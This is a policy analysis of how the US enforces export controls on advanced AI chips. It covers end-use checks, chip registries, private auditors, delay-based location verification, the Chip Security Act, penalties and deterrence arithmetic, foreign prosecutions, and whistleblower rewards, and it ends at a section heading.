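The rating is "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found.

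Choosing which shipments to inspect is laborious. Specialists search millions of records, largely by hand, and a senior BIS official compared this to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at shipments that were 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. A smuggler who needs a few weeks to move servers out of Malaysia would have finished long before either specialist picked the shipment.

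The second step, advance notice, gives a dishonest company time to borrow servers or set up dummies. BIS can't simply drop the notice, because its officers work in other countries with the company's consent or its government's help. Local authorities may be able to enter a building or stop a truck when American officers cannot. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked his country to monitor every arriving shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. He had also formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules for data centers.

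BIS has less freedom to investigate in China, where Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit its work, according to Grunewald and Fist. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 174 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, about one for every 10,000 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its authority or pose little risk. The objection is fair, and the ratio is a poor measure of how often BIS checks the most sensitive goods.

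More seriously, BIS lost track of checks it had already approved. Of the 642 it approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 stayed open for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. Another 13 had unsatisfactory results, but BIS had failed to add the Chinese companies to its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but rejected the conclusion that its enforcement had been inadequate, because end-use checks are only one part of it. The lapses are directly relevant to the conditions attached to H200 licences for China.

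BIS can add a company that turns officers away to the Unverified List, but it has rarely done so. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 94 checks related to Russia and Belarus ended as "unverified", and only eight led to a listing.

BIS has more leverage when a sale needs a licence, because it can make access for inspectors a condition of the sale. Since November it has been able to do this for most sales to Malaysia and the four other countries covered by the new licence requirement.

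### The missing registry

An inspector in Johor needs a list of the chips that should be there, but BIS has no central registry that could provide one. Licence applications and export filings give BIS quantities and end users, but they cover past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. The EAR's general record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs, but data centers in BIS's validated end-user programme, which approves certain buyers in advance, must keep them and report twice a year.

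In 2023, Schneider and colleagues proposed a registry of controlled chips. Sellers would register each chip under a unique number, and report later sales and any chips that were lost or destroyed. BIS would then visit the registered owners of randomly chosen chips. They estimated that with 5,000 inspections a year, BIS could be more than 90% confident that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. They put the cost at under $5 million a year.

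Grunewald and Fist's 2025 version would require less. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items in a transaction involving a foreign place or company would have to notify BIS within a month, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. They believe BIS could do this with its existing powers and budget. The threshold spares small dealers some paperwork, but if a server counts as one item, a dealer could sell 100 eight-chip servers, containing 800 chips, without notifying BIS. A dealer could also avoid reporting a larger order by splitting it, unless BIS added up sales over time.

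A reseller who sends servers to Shenzhen won't report the transfer, but the registry would still list that reseller as the owner, and BIS could ask to see the servers. Failing to report the transfer would itself be a violation, which may be easier to prove than a conspiracy. If a serial number turned up at a Chinese university, BIS could start with the last registered owner instead of working forward from the manufacturer's first sale.

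The registry would also have to track chips until they are taken out of service. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the control of AI chips to that of fissile material, and includes among the controls checking that obsolete chips have been decommissioned. Without this check, an owner could report 200 chips as scrapped and then sell them.

Coverage will be weakest where foreign companies sell chips to each other. Avellar and Grunewald want a registry to include those sales, but they doubt that resellers and governments everywhere would cooperate.

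### Private auditors and who pays them

Grunewald's *Export Auditors* proposes that private companies do most of the inspecting. BIS would require importers of certain goods to hire an accredited auditor, either as a licence condition or in return for a licence exemption. Applicants for accreditation could include accounting firms, chip manufacturers, new specialist firms, and inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV. Each auditor would submit a plan to BIS for approval, then visit the sites and report suspected violations. Auditors could also develop cheaper inspection methods.

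Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. So few inspections can be enough because each one covers a whole site. For example, if a million chips were spread evenly over 140 sites, 70 random visits a month for six months would have about a 95% chance of reaching any particular site, though the auditor would still have to notice that the chip was missing.

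Auditing a million chips would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 a visit. That seems low for a trip abroad and a proper test of the hardware, but even at ten times that cost, a year of audits would come to only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need six to 14 people to run the programme. Each million chips would require 840 visits a year, almost half the number of post-shipment verifications BIS made in 2025 for all products.

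The importer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a client will probably lose that client, and an importer with something to hide will look for a lenient firm. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Some evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are hired affects what they report. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand sourced the auditors who inspected its suppliers, and found that in-house auditors recorded more violations.

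Grunewald proposes putting BIS in charge of the auditors, with the power to decide which firms could do the work, approve their plans and penalize any that failed to carry them out. If the penalties included loss of accreditation, a firm that protected one client would risk losing all its export clients. But an auditor can make every visit in the plan and still not look very hard. Manufacturers would also have a conflict of interest if they did the inspections, since Nvidia, for example, would be inspecting customers to whom it hoped to sell more chips.

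BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to importers and paying the auditors from a common fund, so that no importer could choose a lenient one. It could also send its own officers to randomly selected sites soon after the auditor's visit and compare the results. Repeating one visit in 20 would add 42 checks a year per million chips.

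## Verifying location from the chip itself

Between visits, nobody outside the Johor company can tell whether its 2,400 H100s are still in Johor. A check over the network could partly solve this problem. The cryptographic test that exposes a dummy server also works remotely, and the response time puts an upper limit on how far away the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald, who call this delay-based location verification, think it could be in place within about a year. They rate it as highly effective, although no one has yet used it to enforce export controls.

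### How the measurement works

The method needs a computer at a known place, called a landmark server. Suppose there is one in Singapore, 25 km from the data center in Johor. A check has four steps:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
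3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then verifies the signature with the public key.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from this chip and not from another computer closer to Singapore.

The limit on distance comes from the speed of the signal. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and on a round trip it has to cover the distance twice, so

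distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × round trip in milliseconds

If the signed reply reaches the Singapore server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in mainland China. This would hold even if part of the route were faster than fibre, because at the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond, a signal could make the round trip in 10 milliseconds only if the chip were within 1,500 km.

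The true distance is usually much shorter than the bound. Cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays signals, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the bound. A 3-millisecond reply from a chip in Johor shows only that the chip is within 300 km of the server, but that is enough to rule out China.

| Fastest reply to the Singapore server | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
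|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Several Southeast Asian countries, but not mainland China |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | Most of Southeast Asia and much of China |

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, it could be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, or in neighboring Johor on a congested connection. The server should therefore repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because a single quick reply limits how far away the chip can be, even if every other reply is slow. If all the replies for a week are slow, someone should examine the network, and an inspector may have to visit.

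The required reply time depends on how close the data center is to China. At a site 100 km from the Chinese border, a chip would have to answer a server next door within 1 millisecond, and signing the reply alone might take longer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near places with a high risk of diversion. Each server's reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

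Even a dense network can't pinpoint the building a chip is in. The method is therefore nearly useless for the H200s that BIS has licensed for China, since a chip in an approved Shanghai data center and one in a military laboratory across the city would reply with much the same delay. The delay also doesn't show who owns or uses the chip. If the Johor company sold its servers to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, in breach of the headquarters rule, the replies would not change.

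### The prototype, the costs and Nvidia's software

According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a rudimentary version that works on H100s, so the method needs no new hardware, at least for that model. The manufacturer would have to update the firmware, the basic software that runs the chip, so that the chip could respond to landmark servers.

Brass and Aarne estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, for chips that sell for about $30,000 each. The low end matches Grunewald's estimate for human auditors, but the servers could test every connected chip every day.

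These figures leave out the follow-up work when a chip fails the test. Hendrycks and colleagues class adding geolocation to firmware as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear limits and clear criteria for success. They class enforcing export controls as "wicked", because each solution tends to create new difficulties.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that data center operators can install to monitor their chips, and confirmed that it was developing its own way to estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald described the location feature as still under development and said it would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

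Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were Blackwells. If so, a feature that works only on Blackwells would have missed the other half, even if every Blackwell owner had installed the software. A buyer who plans to send chips to China also won't install it voluntarily. The software would be much more useful for enforcement if sellers made it a condition of sale, or BIS made it a condition of a licence, because a missing report would then be a warning sign.

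If Nvidia runs the servers, BIS has to trust Nvidia's timings, since the signature shows which chip replied but not how long it took. BIS or an independent auditor could run a few servers of its own and compare the results with Nvidia's.

### Chips that send no signal

Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can respond to a challenge only once it is installed and connected, so the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap, since the Super Micro servers allegedly sent on from Southeast Asia to China were quite possibly never switched on at their declared destination.

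A deadline would make a chip's failure to respond informative. If the contract had required every chip to respond from Southeast Asia within 60 days of delivery, the dummy servers could not have complied. Company-1 could still have claimed that the real servers were in storage, so the deadline would have to cover stored chips too. An owner who missed it would have to plug the servers in or let an inspector do so.

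Location verification would work well with delivering a large order in stages. The Johor company could receive its second batch only after all 2,400 chips in the first had responded from within a few hundred kilometres of Singapore. Someone could still move the chips afterwards, but the company would have needed a real data center to get the second batch.

Installed chips also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as a fault or a power cut. But the Johor company would expect only about 11 failures a year, too few to explain 240 chips that stop responding in the same week. Some owners, such as a bank or a defence ministry, may keep their machines off the internet for security and would need physical inspections instead.

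Location verification is harder to apply to chips that have already been sold. Older models may lack the necessary security features, and a firmware update works only if the owner installs it. The hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China would almost certainly never report their location, so the method is much better at protecting future shipments than at finding those chips.

The arithmetic also holds only if the measurement has not been faked. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary might deceive the system, which is one reason they would combine it with a chip registry and inspections.

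### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has also recommended that Congress pass it.

In December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defense bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding a group of chip measures to it, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed.

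A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which would require businesses to track their chips, on 8 December, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's measures. It reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, so the act was not yet law.

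#### What the act would require

The details below come from the version that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered for the House defense bill in June, and negotiators may have changed some of them since. In Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department gets a series of deadlines:

| Time after the act becomes law | Step for the Commerce Department | Latest date if it becomes law in December 2026 |
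|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and start requiring a mechanism | December 2027 |
| Two years | Assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to two years after that assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it sees fit | December 2030 |

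The requirement would apply to advanced data-center chips, and computers containing them, when someone exports them, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It would apparently cover a server already running in Johor only if the owner sold or moved it.

Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism", which is defined broadly and doesn't have to be built into the hardware. It could be delay-based verification, periodic audits at the customer's site, or statements from a reliable company, usually one with American headquarters, that it still controls all its chips. Commerce could also accept any other method that it thinks gives good evidence against diversion.

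Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An American cloud provider in Johor might only have to certify that its chips are accounted for, while a Malaysian competitor might have to connect its chips to a landmark server. Commerce could also rely entirely on audits and certificates, so passing the act would not necessarily lead to chips reporting their location.

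Some known diversion routes would remain open. The act covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers, so it would probably exclude the RTX 5090 gaming cards that Tsinghua University bought. It also sets no requirements for chips inside the United States. Hao Global could have bought chips without a location mechanism in Texas, and a smuggler who ignores the licence requirement would ignore the mechanism requirement too. But if manufacturers put location checks in the firmware of every chip they make, chips bought in Texas would have them.

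The bill's deadlines have become longer since its introduction. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, notes that the original gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, half the present time. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a company might know when to expect one, and that Commerce may keep a record of every chip's location and user but doesn't have to. Both criticisms also apply to the June text.

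A less conspicuous change, to the reporting duty, may matter more. The committee version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June version, the rule "may" include one. If Commerce left the duty out, a manufacturer could see 240 chips stop responding and have no specific obligation under this act to tell anyone.

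Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and did not serve national security, because too many foreign chips without such mechanisms were on the market. It would have to give Congress its reasons, with figures, at least 30 days before granting the waiver.

The act would cost BIS $12 million through 2031 and add work for ten full-time employees, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the March version. The estimate covers writing rules, handling licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. It doesn't mention more officers abroad, who would have to find out why a chip had stopped reporting its location.

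### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Arguments about chip tracking often mix up several functions. They differ in what would happen if a server from Johor turned up in Shenzhen:

| Function | What it does | Effect on the server in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip answers timed challenges | It keeps working but can no longer give a quick reply to the Singapore server |
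| Geofencing | The chip refuses to run, or runs worse, outside an approved area | It stops or slows down by itself |
| Kill switch | Someone sends a command that disables the chip | It stops if the command reaches it |
| Backdoor | Someone has undisclosed access to the chip | An outsider might read or change what it is doing |

Location reporting gives the least control of these functions. BIS can use it to learn that something is probably wrong, and roughly when it happened, but it doesn't stop the new owner in Shenzhen from training models. A provider that rents out computing power can cut off a customer without any of these functions, because it keeps the machines.

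Under the June text, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation (such as kill switches or geofencing), mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But the text does not ban Commerce from requiring them, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Customers who fear that the US government might one day demand a kill switch therefore get only limited reassurance.

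The functions are also technically separate. A chip can sign a random number without giving the server any control over its other work, and Avellar and Grunewald propose only a limited interface between the location feature and the rest of the chip. The manufacturer could add a kill switch in a later update, but that risk exists with any chip whose maker can change its firmware, whether or not the chip reports its location.

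### Objections from industry and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has said that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview).

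Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. Still, his account is consistent with the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work, and together they make it hard to defend calling location verification "infeasible". It is fairer to call it untested, since a prototype doesn't show how many false alarms the system would produce across a million chips in dozens of countries.

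Nvidia has publicly objected to built-in controls on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a backdoor or kill switch built into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, like the feature that finds a lost phone. This distinction explains how Nvidia can oppose built-in controls while developing its own location software.

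The argument is strong against kill switches but much weaker against location reporting. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could shut down data centers around the world, and a mistaken command could shut down an honest customer's chips. A similar attack on location reporting might produce false alarms or reveal roughly where some chips are. Still, any software that communicates with the outside adds some risk to a machine holding a valuable model, so outside experts should be able to examine the code.

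As for privacy, a timed reply reveals the chip's maximum possible distance from a known server. That is less than the seller already knows, because it has the data center's address. The June text would also allow a government record of every chip's location and current user, which is more sensitive and would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

Reber was writing soon after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

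Beijing has other reasons to object, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and location checks would make smuggling harder. In July 2026 it also denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

But it is not unreasonable to worry about foreign hardware that sends data home, and the US government has the same worry about Chinese vehicles. The same defense bill would ban them from the United States until at least 2042. Shepardson and Freifeld note that the Biden administration justified an earlier restriction on these vehicles by citing the risk that sensitive data about drivers would reach China. A Malaysian or Brazilian customer could apply the same reasoning to an American chip.

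The bill's sponsors answer that verification could make American chips easier to buy. In the original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), they argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The Johor company now needs a licence for every new batch of servers, so faster approval could well be worth sending a daily message to Singapore. But this benefit depends on Commerce relaxing the controls, and the June version only requires it to recommend such changes. If a customer still didn't want American software reporting from its data center, Commerce could use its freedom to vary the mechanism and allow audits instead.

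## Investigating and punishing diversion

Suppose 240 of the Johor company's chips stop responding to the server in Singapore, and an inspector finds that 30 servers are missing from the racks. BIS has to stop the servers if they are still in transit, find out who sent them, and have those people penalized. It can do part of this on its own authority, but it needs American prosecutors and courts, or the police and customs officers of the country where the servers are, for the rest.

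### From a hold to an indictment

The first few days matter most. BIS agents can detain cargo at an American port, but servers going from Johor to Shenzhen won't pass through one. BIS would have to ask Malaysian customs to hold the servers, and would need to know roughly where they were.

Finding the sender takes longer. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns that companies under investigation may receive administrative subpoenas, orders to preserve documents, requests to interview key staff and sometimes demands to copy their computers. Investigators can also check shipping papers, which may name a false recipient, against bank records of who paid. Shipping papers for ALX Solutions, a Californian company, allegedly named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the final recipients, while the money came from companies in China and Hong Kong that the papers didn't list as recipients.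 The alleged exports began in October 2022, and prosecutors brought charges in August 2025.

Civil and criminal investigations often run at the same time. For a conviction, prosecutors must prove that the accused broke the law wilfully, and private messages can help prove this. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes court records in which one defendant in the alleged plot to ship servers through Thailand told another, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA".

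BIS can impose a civil penalty with less proof. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) explains that a July 2025 settlement with Cadence Design Systems, an exporter of chip-design software, depended on the EAR's broad definition of knowledge and not only on what the company actually knew.

| Measure | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining cargo at an American port | BIS, working with customs | Does not reach goods already abroad |
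| Civil penalty | BIS | The company needs money that BIS can collect |
| Denial order, which bars a person from dealing in goods under the EAR | BIS | Dishonest suppliers may ignore it |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce | A new company can buy in place of the listed one |
| Indictment and prison | Justice Department, grand jury and courts | The accused has to be within reach |
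| Forfeiture of chips or money | Usually the Justice Department and a court | The property has to be within reach |
| Searching a warehouse abroad | The foreign government | The conduct may be legal there |
| Extradition | The foreign government and its courts | Usually requires a treaty and an offence under both countries' laws |

A denial order is the fastest penalty. BIS can issue a temporary one for 180 days, and renew it, without waiting for a trial if it needs to prevent an imminent violation. If the Johor company's director received such an order, Nvidia, every server maker and resellers abroad would have to stop supplying that person. After a criminal conviction, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

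### The maximum penalties

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the head of enforcement at BIS. Twice the value is the higher figure for any order above $187,000, which is less than the price of a single eight-chip server. The maximum criminal penalty for each violation under the Export Control Reform Act is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges such as smuggling, which carries up to ten years.

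BIS sometimes uses its full civil powers. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, twice the value of the $126 million in chipmaking equipment the company had illegally shipped to China through a Korean subsidiary. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, but Applied Materials and Cadence account for about $392 million of that. Both are large companies with much to lose, and neither case involved AI chips, so the total is poor evidence that BIS can collect penalties from chip brokers.

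### A deterrence calculation

Consider a broker who orders $180 million worth of servers and would make $50 million by sending them to China. The order is close in size to one in the Thai case, for 750 servers at $170 million. If the authorities catch the broker, they take the $50 million and collect a fine of twice the order's value, or $360 million. The broker's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is

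50 − (chance of being caught and made to pay) × (50 + 360)

This reaches zero when the chance is 50 ÷ 410, or about 12%. Below that, a broker who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk would go ahead.

The break-even chance depends heavily on the assumed profit. A draft pitch in the Thai case allegedly promised millions per order, and a $5 million profit would lower the break-even chance to 1.4%. But Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 times the manufacturer's price or more. At 1.5 times, the broker would make $90 million before expenses, and the break-even chance would be 20%.

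The 12% chance depends on both catching the broker and collecting the money. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is discovered. If the same were true of the broker's scheme, the authorities would have to collect the full amount about half the time to reach 12%, and they can't collect it from someone who lives in China or from a company with no money.

| Situation | Loss if caught | Break-even chance |
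|---|---|---|
| Broker pays twice the order's value and loses the profit | $410 million | 12% |
| Broker pays four times the order's value and loses the profit | $770 million | 6.5% |
| The buyer is a shell company with $5 million left, and the profit is gone | $5 million | None: the scheme pays even if BIS always catches it |
| Broker is out of reach, with no assets that BIS can collect | Nothing | None |
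| The shell pays no fine, but the broker loses the profit and goes to prison | $250 million, if the broker counts prison as a $200 million loss | 20% |

The $200 million figure for prison is a guess, and for some people no sum would make up for years in prison. But a person can't escape a prison sentence by abandoning a shell company, as they can with a fine. Prison also threatens employees who help with a scheme for a salary and don't get most of the profit. It is likely to be the main deterrent for these people, provided they live in or travel to a country that will arrest them.

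Fines should work better on established companies. If a server maker earns 10% on the same $180 million order, its profit is $18 million, and a 5% chance of the maximum fine would erase its expected profit. Even a foreign company may choose to pay. Exyte Management, a European firm, agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in January 2026 because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred controlled equipment within China to a factory on the Entity List.

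The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that exporters do too little to check their buyers partly because civil penalties are tightly capped. The calculation suggests that the cap is a smaller problem than the difficulty of proving what the seller knew when a false buyer has deceived it.

### Money and staff at BIS

Budget figures for BIS are easy to misread because some cover the whole agency, including licensing and supply chain work, while others cover only the enforcement unit. That unit polices every kind of controlled good, so none of these figures is a budget for AI chips alone.

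| Fiscal year | Whole agency | Enforcement unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $191 million | $87 million |
| 2026 | About $235 million | $122 million |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million |
| 2027, House bill | $450 million | Not given separately |
| 2027, Senate bill | $414.2 million | Not given separately |

The agency figure for 2025 comes from New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a report on a congressional hearing. The House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary* gives an increase of $44 million for 2026. That agrees with the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, which puts the House's $450 million for 2027 at $215 million above the 2026 level. The Senate figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce,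 Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

Neither bill was law in early December 2026, although the fiscal year had begun on 1 October. Congress had passed a stopgap funding the government until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026), and an amendment before the House on 8 December proposed extending it to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgaps generally hold agencies near the previous year's rate, so BIS may go almost half the year without most of the increase. The year before, BIS had asked for $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025) and received about $235 million.

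The 2027 request would raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, according to Kessler. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers on the agency's licensing side who would support enforcement by deciding whether items needed a licence and testifying in criminal trials. The whole agency would have 1,077 positions.

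Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, with most of the increase coming in 2022 and 2023. BIS used that money mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, so not all of the growth went to China cases.

Counts of the officers abroad also vary. At the February 2026 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said that 11 export control officers were doing end-use checks overseas. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also gives the number as 11, as of 2025, and states that dozens of countries have no assigned officer. Kessler's July figure of 25 "enforcement officials" may include new officers as well as other staff, such as agents who investigate companies from an embassy but don't necessarily count servers.

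### What other governments can charge

A foreign police force needs an offence under its own law. The countries that chips commonly pass through have taken different approaches:

| Place | What the authorities can charge | A buyer who told no lies but later sent the chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fraud against the company that supplied the servers | Probably not guilty of fraud |
| Malaysia | Exporting or transshipping American AI chips without a permit, or a false customs declaration | Guilty if there was no permit |
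| Taiwan | Smuggling controlled goods, once new controls on AI servers take effect | Guilty if there was no permit |
| China | Nothing for resale alone | Not guilty |

Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it won't let companies use deception to get around them. In early 2025 its police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and prosecutors charged three over servers that a shell company had claimed to be buying for itself. The three are charged with fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, for allegedly lying to the suppliers about where the servers would end up. Fraud charges suit the false-buyer schemes that make up most of the known cases, but they are poorly suited to cases where an honest owner decides a year later to sell.

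Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. The Johor company would therefore break Malaysian law if it trucked its servers out of the country without one, whatever it had told the seller. The permit requirement would not cover a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary next door, because the servers would stay in Malaysia, but that sale would still violate the American headquarters rule.

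Taiwan has gone furthest in charging company employees. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, over servers containing B300 chips (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four of them. In October, prosecutors in New Taipei indicted ten more people for allegedly reselling restricted American chips to Hong Kong for delivery to China. Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026) calls those chips military-grade but doesn't describe them as AI accelerators.

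The same month, Taiwan announced that it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports a maximum penalty of five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. The fine is about 0.05% of the broker's $180 million order, so nearly all of the deterrent comes from the prison term. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the new controls to commitments in a trade agreement under which the United States cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods. Washington may get more help by tying export controls to trade agreements than by asking each government to enforce American law as a favour.

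Local offences also affect extradition. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore and Malaysia, but courts there will normally ask whether the conduct is also a crime in their own country. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China, so a suspect in Taiwan is more likely to face a Taiwanese court than an American one.

Selling smuggled H100s in China does not break Chinese law. The licence requirement is an American rule that China opposes and has not adopted. A trader who hid servers from Chinese customs might be guilty of a customs offence, but that wouldn't affect a shop in Shenzhen that bought them later. Chinese companies may also find it riskier to help American investigators. In May 2026 a lawyer told Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk, that cooperation would be harder now that China had used its blocking law to tell businesses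 to ignore some American sanctions. The lawyer still expected some companies to cooperate because they need to please their American or European suppliers.

### Paying whistleblowers

Smuggling servers involves many people. In the Gatekeeper case, warehouse workers relabelled the chips on instructions from a group chat, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In the Super Micro case, compliance staff were suspicious long before prosecutors brought charges. Any of these people could have told BIS something that would otherwise have taken it months to find out. A tip might also arrive while the servers were still in a warehouse, but evidence from bank records rarely arrives that early.

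A Senate panel backed a whistleblower programme at BIS in July 2025. One possible model is the programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets and pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Ten per cent of the broker's maximum fine would be $36 million, more than most bribes a smuggler could offer a warehouse worker to keep quiet.

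But an informant promised 10% of a fine gets nothing if the shell company never pays it. BIS would do better to pay rewards from a common fund and base them on the value of the chips that a tip helped to stop. It would also need to protect informants in Malaysia or Taiwan, where American employment law won't help them. Whistleblower reports already prompt some investigations, according to Morrison Foerster, so the idea is plausible, but that doesn't show how many more tips a reward would bring in.

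### Raising the penalties

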